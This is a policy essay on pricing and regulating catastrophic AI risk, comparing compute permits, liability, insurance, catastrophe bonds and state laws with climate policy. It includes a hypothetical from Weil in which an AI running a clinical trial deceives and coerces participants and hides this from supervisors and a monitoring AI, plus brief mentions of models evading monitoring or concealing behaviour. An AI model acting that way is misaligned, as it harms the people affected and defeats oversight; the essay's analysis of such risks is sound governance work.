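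Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and presents permits as one layer of regulation among several. In his scheme the multiplier has to account for the difference between compute and harm, so it matters more than the compute figure, even though it is harder to measure. Developers might also split a large run into smaller ones to avoid needing permits. Even with poor evaluations, rationing compute could reduce risk if larger runs tend to produce more dangerous models, but that connection weakens as developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek, which US export rules had cut off from the best chips, matched leading models at a fraction of their cost. A cap on compute would encourage every developer to look for similar savings.

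Bornstein and Bedi designed their own trading scheme to reduce energy use and help universities and smaller firms compete, not to prevent catastrophes. It would reward companies that run their models with fewer computations. They also worry about a few companies controlling the most powerful AI. Cheaper models could spread that control more widely, but they could also give more people access to dangerous abilities.

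Christoph also overstates the carbon-pricing precedent. He notes that emissions covered by the EU's carbon market have fallen by about 47%, but Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues credit the carbon price itself with a cut of about 7%, mostly in years when allowances were cheap.

### Damages for accidents and near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that AI calls for a different instrument from climate change. He observes that economists can estimate what a tonne of CO2 adds to climate damage, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, so a tax works better than a lawsuit. With AI, nobody knows how much one decision by a developer adds to the risk, but investigators will often be able to trace actual harm to a particular system and the people responsible for it. Weil would therefore make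 developers pay for the harm their systems cause.

Weil favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm its system causes, however careful it was. The usual alternative is negligence, under which a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Weil expects courts applying that standard to require only well-established precautions. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so those precautions may not be enough. A developer that pays for every accident has a reason to look for better methods, much as a carbon price rewards emissions cuts that no regulator has thought of.

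But no court could collect damages for a large enough catastrophe. The developer would be bankrupt, or the legal system might no longer function. Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, struggles to find volunteers, and deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.

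The system could have caused much more harm if it had hidden its behaviour until it had a more ambitious goal. Suppose the jury decides that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

The court would add this sum, $20 million per participant, as punitive damages, bringing the total award to $2.01 billion. A developer that expected such awards would have good reason to test the system more thoroughly before using it.

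The award depends almost entirely on the jury's estimate of the risk. At 0.02% the punitive damages would be $200 million, and at 2% they would be $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators must also estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. That is true, but a required safety test may be worth its cost whether the probability is 0.02% or 2%, while the damages differ a hundredfold.

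The calculation also assumes that every equally risky deployment leads to a lawsuit. Suppose ten developers each run the same 0.2% risk, but only one has an accident that exposes it. Together they create $20 billion of expected harm but pay only $2 billion in punitive damages. For each developer to face the full cost in advance, the one that has the accident would have to pay $20 billion.

Weil accepts that his approach fails if catastrophes are likely to happen without smaller warning cases first, because developers could then expect never to pay for the largest risks. It would also do too little if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents didn't reduce the chance of a large one. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but that judgement is hard to test. A system able to hide its behaviour until it could do serious damage would be especially dangerous and unlikely to cause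 a smaller warning case first.

He also sees legal obstacles. US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to make them many times larger than ordinary damages. In his example they are 200 times larger. He thinks state courts could change these rules, but would prefer that legislators do so in advance, because liability influences developers only if they expect it. Developers could also move to countries with weaker laws, unless governments agreed to enforce one another's judgments.

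Courts can't compensate for every kind of harm either. Weil doubts that a court could hold Meta liable if it published a model, Chinese developers learned from it, and OpenAI then rushed out a system that injured people. He therefore thinks open publication may need direct regulation. He would also use prizes and grants to support safety research, because some of its benefits go to rivals, as with clean technology.

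### Developers that couldn't pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it could cause, and so has too little reason to prevent them. Suppose a developer with $20 billion runs a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm to society is $2 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $40 million. It wouldn't spend $100 million to remove the risk, even though society would gain a net $1.9 billion.

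Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no AI company could cover the worst cases alone. He cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks which developers could pay for a smaller disaster costing $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Using mid-2025 finances, he finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, while smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money if their investors had stayed calm, and OpenAI has grown a great deal since.

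Trout concludes that other problems matter more for the major developers. They are racing for market share and may underestimate rare disasters, and rivals can copy their safety research. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. His conclusion is reasonable for disasters of that size. But he based the $20 billion on what insurers can cover rather than on how much harm AI might do, so his conclusion doesn't refute Friedman's concern about much larger disasters.

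Friedman would make the industry share any damages that the responsible company can't pay. If a disaster cost $100 billion and the company responsible could pay $20 billion, the other leading developers would owe the remaining $80 billion. A developer judged to account for a quarter of their combined risk would pay $20 billion of that. Each would then have a reason to monitor its competitors and share safety tools with them, though Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to protect this cooperation.

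Sharing the cost could also make a developer less careful, because its rivals would pay part of it. Friedman's main protection is to make the responsible company use up its own money before its rivals contribute. He recognises that if the company went bankrupt, its staff and technology might go to someone less scrupulous, so he also considers having rivals contribute sooner and the company repay them over time.

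Dividing the bill is harder. Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, but suggests estimating riskiness from compute, model size and AI revenue. Two developers of the same size would owe the same amount even if one had much better safeguards. The formula needs a measure of safety, which evaluators would have to supply, as they would for Christoph's permits.

### When insurance makes developers safer

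Insurance can make companies less careful because somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by inspecting customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing cover to those that don't take precautions. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, but he doesn't claim that every insurance requirement would help.

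He thinks insurance has the most potential for rare catastrophes that injure people other than the developer's customers. A developer already has good reason to fix a chatbot that invents facts, because a more reliable one will sell better. Preventing a disaster that may never happen brings no such advantage, but an insurer that charged for the risk every year would make the developer consider it sooner.

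A badly designed insurance requirement would waste this potential. Trout expects that if the law made many companies buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, or make little effort to study them. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little reason to challenge it.

Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to carry insurance, of at least $2 billion each, against specified catastrophes such as biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure. He would ban captives. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, but he expects the ordinary market to fall well short of $2 billion. Developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer they own together,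 or the government could make insurance companies provide joint cover. Nuclear plant owners in the United States already rely on specialised insurers of both kinds.

A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who know far more about AI than insurers do. But those engineers would be judging the models of companies that own the mutual, and all the members would save money in the short run if the mutual underestimated the risk. Trout would require the mutual to have a high financial strength rating, partly to help it resist this pressure.

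Even an independent insurer would struggle to set the right price. Critics of Trout's approach point to cyber insurance, where premiums depend heavily on a company's size and industry. Trout replies that a crude premium could still discourage developers from releasing systems too quickly, and that insurers can require particular precautions even when they can't price them. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to log in with more than a password. However, a premium based only on size would have the same weakness as a tax on compute.

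### Insurers' retreat from AI

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risk rather than price it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

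CSIS traces the retreat mainly to a lack of information. Insurers can't see which models their customers use, or whether the safeguards they describe exist, and they have too little data on how often AI causes losses. Claims could also arrive all at once, and insurance depends on most customers not having an accident at the same time. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) warn in *AI Governance through Markets* that many businesses rely on the same few models, so a single fault could spread across industries.

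Some specialised insurers offer AI cover and ask about safeguards before selling it, but they cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. When an insurer excludes AI from a policy, the company has no premium to reduce and no list of precautions to follow, so it must either stop using AI or carry the risk itself. Weil has suggested that developers of potentially dangerous models shouldn't be allowed to deploy them without insurance or enough capital to cover the risk. In today's market, such a rule could amount to a ban for any developer without that capital.

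CSIS wants a federal database of AI incidents and licensed organisations to check companies' safeguards, so that insurers can price the risk. It also wants Congress to prepare a government backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps nuclear operators' liability and makes them insure up to the cap. Weil opposes that model for AI because it moves the largest risks from developers to the public. CSIS is mainly concerned that businesses will adopt AI too slowly, whereas Weil wants developers to slow down when their systems aren't safe. Trout suggests that a backstop could work somewhat like Pigou's tax if the government charged developers for the risk it took on, but officials would then have to price risks that insurers couldn't.

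### Bonds that pay out after a catastrophe

Investors already take on some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and a developer would pay them a yearly return. If a specified disaster occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. The fund could pay even if the developer went bankrupt, so it would solve the judgment-proof problem for losses up to the amount it holds.

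The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand that 2% plus four to six times that amount on top. The developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the fund each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Even $500 million is only 0.05% of the $1 trillion catastrophe in Weil's example. According to the article, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if governments required developers to take part.

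To encourage safety, each developer's payments would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index based on audits and independent tests. The incentive would be weak at first. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if a better score reduced its rate from 14% to 10%. Leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so saving $4 million is unlikely to change their plans.

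The bonds also need a clear rule for when investors lose their money. A court judgment would be accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not match the actual damage. Payment based on losses across the industry would avoid disputes over which company was responsible, but would weaken each company's reason to be careful.

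AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers and regulators had assumed. But investors might also avoid the bonds because they couldn't judge the risk, or because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time. With no history of AI catastrophes to check against, they would have to rely heavily on the index, so a low bond price could just reflect the evaluators' mistakes.

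## Prescriptive AI rules, and which climate lessons carry over

Lawmakers who have acted on catastrophic AI risk have mostly written rules instead of setting prices. A rule doesn't require anyone to put a dollar value on the risk, but somebody still has to decide which precautions are good enough. Under the American state laws passed so far, the developer makes most of those decisions.

### What the law requires now

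California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify models that could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards they apply and how they protect unreleased models from theft. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count as a serious incident, even if nobody gets hurt.

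New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original bill was too broad and not specific enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how amendments brought it into line with California's law. In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

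Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and goes further, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is less than 0.6% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. Under the act as adopted, the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026.

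The American laws are looser than an emission standard. Under similar rules, the owner of the coal plant in the earlier examples would choose an emission limit, publish it and pay a fine for exceeding it. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. A developer also takes a legal risk if it promises a strict safeguard and fails to deliver it, which may encourage vague promises. But outsiders can compare the published frameworks and criticise the weakest.

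Congress may replace all three state laws. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power to block models would be much closer to a licence than anything the states have passed.

### Regulation first, lawsuits second

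Weil wrote his case for liability in reply to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which proposes using liability only to fill the gap until proper regulation exists and to support that regulation afterwards. If van der Merwe and his co-authors had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation.

One reason they give is that no court can collect more than a developer owns. But lawsuits also work poorly for smaller harms. A victim has to show that a particular developer's carelessness led to the injury, and someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. Damage to an election may leave nobody with an injury that a court can compensate. Cases can take years or decades, and most settle, so judges seldom get to say what reasonable care means for AI.

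Liability also relies on each developer's own estimate of the risk. Suppose three developers each have a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm from each model is $100 million. Each developer would earn $60 million by releasing its model. Two of them estimate the expected harm at $100 million and $150 million, and decide against release. The third estimates it at $40 million and releases its model. All three would have to pay for any harm in full, yet the most optimistic one still releases a model it shouldn't. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins the auction. They would require every developer of a sufficiently powerful model to take certain precautions, whatever it thinks of the risk.

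Fear of lawsuits can even discourage developers from looking for dangers, because under negligence law a record of known risks could help a victim prove that the developer was careless. Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of the three co-authors, has since taken a harder line in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). He calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects, noting that society depends heavily on developers to discover these risks. Strict liability would weaken the incentive to avoid looking, since the victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. But Ramakrishnan still defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for such lawsuits.

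Lawsuits can still do some things that regulators can't. A court can judge an accident that regulators didn't anticipate, and companies may find it harder to influence dozens of state courts than one agency. Courts also usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, so developers have a reason to do more than the rules require.

The argument for regulation is strong, but the state laws don't yet provide the kind it calls for. Each developer sets its own thresholds for danger, so the optimistic developer in the example could write its $40 million estimate into its framework and release the model anyway. A fixed test run by an outsider would stop it, but only if the regulator knew what a safe model should pass. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that regulators will know much less than the companies.

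### A limit on danger or a limit on delay

A government that set a firm limit itself would have to choose what to limit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), compares a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe with rules that fix how developers divide their compute. It draws on Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities, although neither rule is a price. A ceiling fixes the risk and lets the delay vary, whereas fixed compute shares fix the delay and let the risk vary.

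His model covers the period between an AI system that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. A developer divides its compute among paying customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard is the chance per month that it happens if it hasn't happened already:

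hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger from running the current model, k is the danger from each step to a stronger model, v is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising S by about 0.69 halves the hazard. The main unknown is how much a month of safety research adds to S.

In Gan's numerical scenario, the government promises that the combined hazard from three companies will never exceed about 4.9% a month, and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. It limits the delay because a foreign rival could catch up in about a year. Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. Even with all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, for a total of about 17 months.

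Development takes 18 months at full speed, or 30 with the permitted 12-month delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it needs more than 30 months, and no policy can meet both the safety requirement and the limit on delay.

Gan describes a plan that keeps them if productivity is at least 69% of what he assumes. The developer spends a year only on safety research, then develops new models at the original pace. By then its compute has quadrupled, so development that would have used half of the original compute needs only an eighth of the new total, and safety research gets the rest. At 69% productivity, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario.

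Customers get no services for all 30 months. They lose everything they would have had in the first two years, but only 13% of the value over five years, because the later services are worth so much more. The model also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, even though the developer would have no customers to help pay for it. With better evidence that safety research works, the government could accept a plan under which customers lose less. If it could rule out safety research being less productive than assumed, seven and a half months of it at the start would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1% over five years.

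If the government instead fixes the compute shares, it knows in advance how long development will take. In one version, research on stronger models gets 7.7% of compute and safety research gets 25%, and development takes 30 months however productive the safety research is. If that research achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer running dangerous models. Under a ceiling that slows development whenever the hazard reaches the limit, the length of the delay is uncertain. It is 12 months at the assumed productivity of safety research, 25 months if productivity is half as high, and 52 months if it is a quarter as high.

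Gan took the 18 months, the 75% risk and the rival's year from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he describes them as judgments. He also derived the productivity of safety research from the group's opinion that a system of outside risk assessment would cut the 75% to 40%. Other forecasters expect far less danger, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. His point that the two promises can conflict doesn't depend on the 75%, but the drop in risk from 75% to 8% does.

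The ceiling protects people less than it appears to, because a hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months would allow a 77% chance of catastrophe. The low risk in Gan's plan comes from the safety research. Assessors would also have to distinguish a hazard of 1.6% per company from one of 3%, with no catastrophes to count. Compute shares are easier to check. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points out that advanced training needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can buy or run inconspicuously. But inspectors would find it harder to tell safety research from research on stronger models, and a developer would gain by labelling the second kind as safety research.

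### Few developers and no meter

Two writers have compared AI with climate policy. Daniel Raimi, an energy researcher writing in Resources in 2026, calls AI "climate change on steroids" because its worst dangers are also global and irreversible but could arrive within years. Steve Newman (2023), in *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, expects AI safety to depend on a patchwork of politically convenient measures, as climate policy has. Neither tests the climate lessons individually. Except where a writer is named, the comparisons below are inferences from the climate evidence, not findings about AI laws.

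A carbon price saves the most money when many polluters have different costs that the regulator doesn't know. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a regulator could inspect each one and set separate requirements, which would be impractical for millions of cars and boilers. A price would still have some advantage, because the developers would know their own costs better than the regulator and might exaggerate them. That advantage would be larger for the many thousands of businesses that use AI, since inspectors couldn't visit them all.

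AI risk has no unit of measurement, which Newman also counts as a difference from global warming. This weakens standards as well as prices, because an inspector can't enforce a limit on something nobody can measure. The most useful precedent from environmental policy is therefore Weitzman's open-pit mine, where the inspector checks the equipment because nobody can meter the seepage. An AI inspector can similarly check whether a developer ran the required tests, secured its models and reported its incidents. However, the mine's regulator knew which equipment worked, while nobody yet knows which safeguards work for the most capable AI, so a detailed list could commit every developer to the wrong ones.

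Training compute is easy to measure, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins better than any human could and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A dangerous specialised model could need as little compute, a thousandth of the amount at which the American laws begin to apply.

### Danger that arrives suddenly

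Weitzman's formula favours a tax on CO2 because the damage builds up slowly. A limit is better suited to harm that rises steeply, as in Gan's scenario, where three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months. Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) uses both instruments for AI. It would cap the compute that developers use for research, to guard against sudden catastrophes, and tax the use of advanced AI to slow job losses, which grow more gradually. Newman also thinks most AI harms grow gradually. His exception is the point at which AI could escape human control, and he says nobody knows where that point is.

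This uncertainty weakens the case for a cap. Suppose a training run causes a $1 trillion catastrophe if its compute passes some threshold, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 units. Each extra unit in that range adds one percentage point of risk, or $10 billion of expected harm. The marginal benefit of cutting compute is therefore flat across the range, as it nearly is for CO2, and the formula favours a charge. If tests then showed that the threshold was between 149 and 151 units, a cap of 149 would clearly be better. Research that narrows the range therefore makes a cap more useful.

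The formula compares instruments by their average results, which makes sense for a policy that a government can repeat and adjust. A government that gets only one chance may reasonably prefer a cap even when a charge does better on average. Raimi borrows a different argument of Weitzman's, that even a small chance of ruin justifies strong climate policy. That argument supports acting early on AI, but it doesn't help a government choose between a charge and a cap.

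### Who would notice the cost

Voters turned against carbon prices that they saw at the petrol pump. Safety rules for a few AI developers would cost most households very little, and Newman expects the total to be trivial compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the energy system. A tax on developers would be nearly as hard for households to notice as the cost of safety rules, so standards should have less of a political advantage over prices for AI than for climate.

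That changes if a policy takes the services away. Under Gan's plan, customers would have no access to the leading developers' services for two and a half years, which they would notice far more than paying a few extra cents for a litre of petrol.

For now, the burdens people notice come from the AI industry rather than its regulation. Raimi cites a report that local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of data-centre investment in the United States, and says more than a dozen states have considered pausing construction. Public anger has lowered carbon taxes, but it could make AI rules stricter. It might also produce the wrong rules, because people object to data centres near them, while the most dangerous model may be running somewhere else. Calero points out that a moratorium on data centres would hold back harmless scientific tools along with the riskiest research.

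### Subsidies that strengthen the regulated

Subsidies for wind and solar power created competitors to coal that could gain from stricter rules, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Heim and colleagues put chip subsidies at $50 billion each in the United States and the European Union, but cheaper and more plentiful chips help the companies that safety rules would restrict. Newman doubts that safe AI will ever beat unsafe AI on cost the way solar power did coal, so subsidies are unlikely to create a safer industry that displaces the dangerous one.

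Companies that test, audit and secure AI models are the closest match. An Illinois law is due to bring them customers from 2028, and they would lose work if the state repealed it. But developers will choose and pay their auditors, who may not want to campaign for rules that their clients dislike. Wind and solar companies had far more money at stake in 2025 and still couldn't save most of their tax credits.

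Some of Raimi's proposals could make strict rules harder to pass. He notes that coal, oil and gas keep local support because they bring jobs and tax revenue, and he advises data-centre developers to offer similar benefits. He also suggests a public fund that would invest revenue from a tax on AI, an idea he says Anthropic and OpenAI support. Both proposals would share the gains from AI more fairly, but they would also give towns and taxpayers a reason to oppose any rule that shrinks the industry.

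Public funding for safety research could still help. Newman observes that governments can't require developers to label AI-generated content until a reliable way of labelling it exists. A subsidy that produced one would make the rule possible, much as tax credits for clean equipment let US regulators justify stricter limits. AI policy also has one advantage over climate policy, because a government can slow AI development without first building a replacement, while closing coal plants is hard until something else supplies the power.

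### Little time to correct a weak start

Europe's carbon market was weak for more than a decade, but the EU still had time to tighten it. Newman recommended similar patience on AI in 2023, advising campaigners to "play a long game" and collect small early victories because he thought the most serious dangers were further off. Three years later, Raimi cites warnings that a catastrophe could come within the next several years and wants governments to start immediately.

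The American laws take effect slowly by comparison. If the 18 months in Gan's scenario began on 1 January 2027, they would end in July 2028, six months after the duty to hire auditors begins in Illinois and six months before the state has to publish its first summary of incidents. A sequence like the one Luo and colleagues modelled, with ten years of subsidies followed by a carbon price, would be far too slow.

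A government might use an emergency pause to make up for a weak law. Calero warns that chips and training methods would keep improving during a short pause, so progress afterwards could be faster than before. Gan finds that this catch-up can reduce the danger, because developers pass through the riskiest stages more quickly. In his scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, while a pause that begins after about month 13 raises it. He gets this result by assuming that moving to a stronger model quickly is no more dangerous than doing so slowly. If haste causes mistakes, it is safer to rely on Calero's warning.

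If AI progresses slowly, the state laws can grow stricter over the years, as Europe's carbon market did. A legislature that can't tell how fast AI will progress could pass the stricter requirements now and have them take effect only when outside tests find specific dangerous abilities. Developers would know in advance what to prepare for, and the public wouldn't have to wait for another vote.
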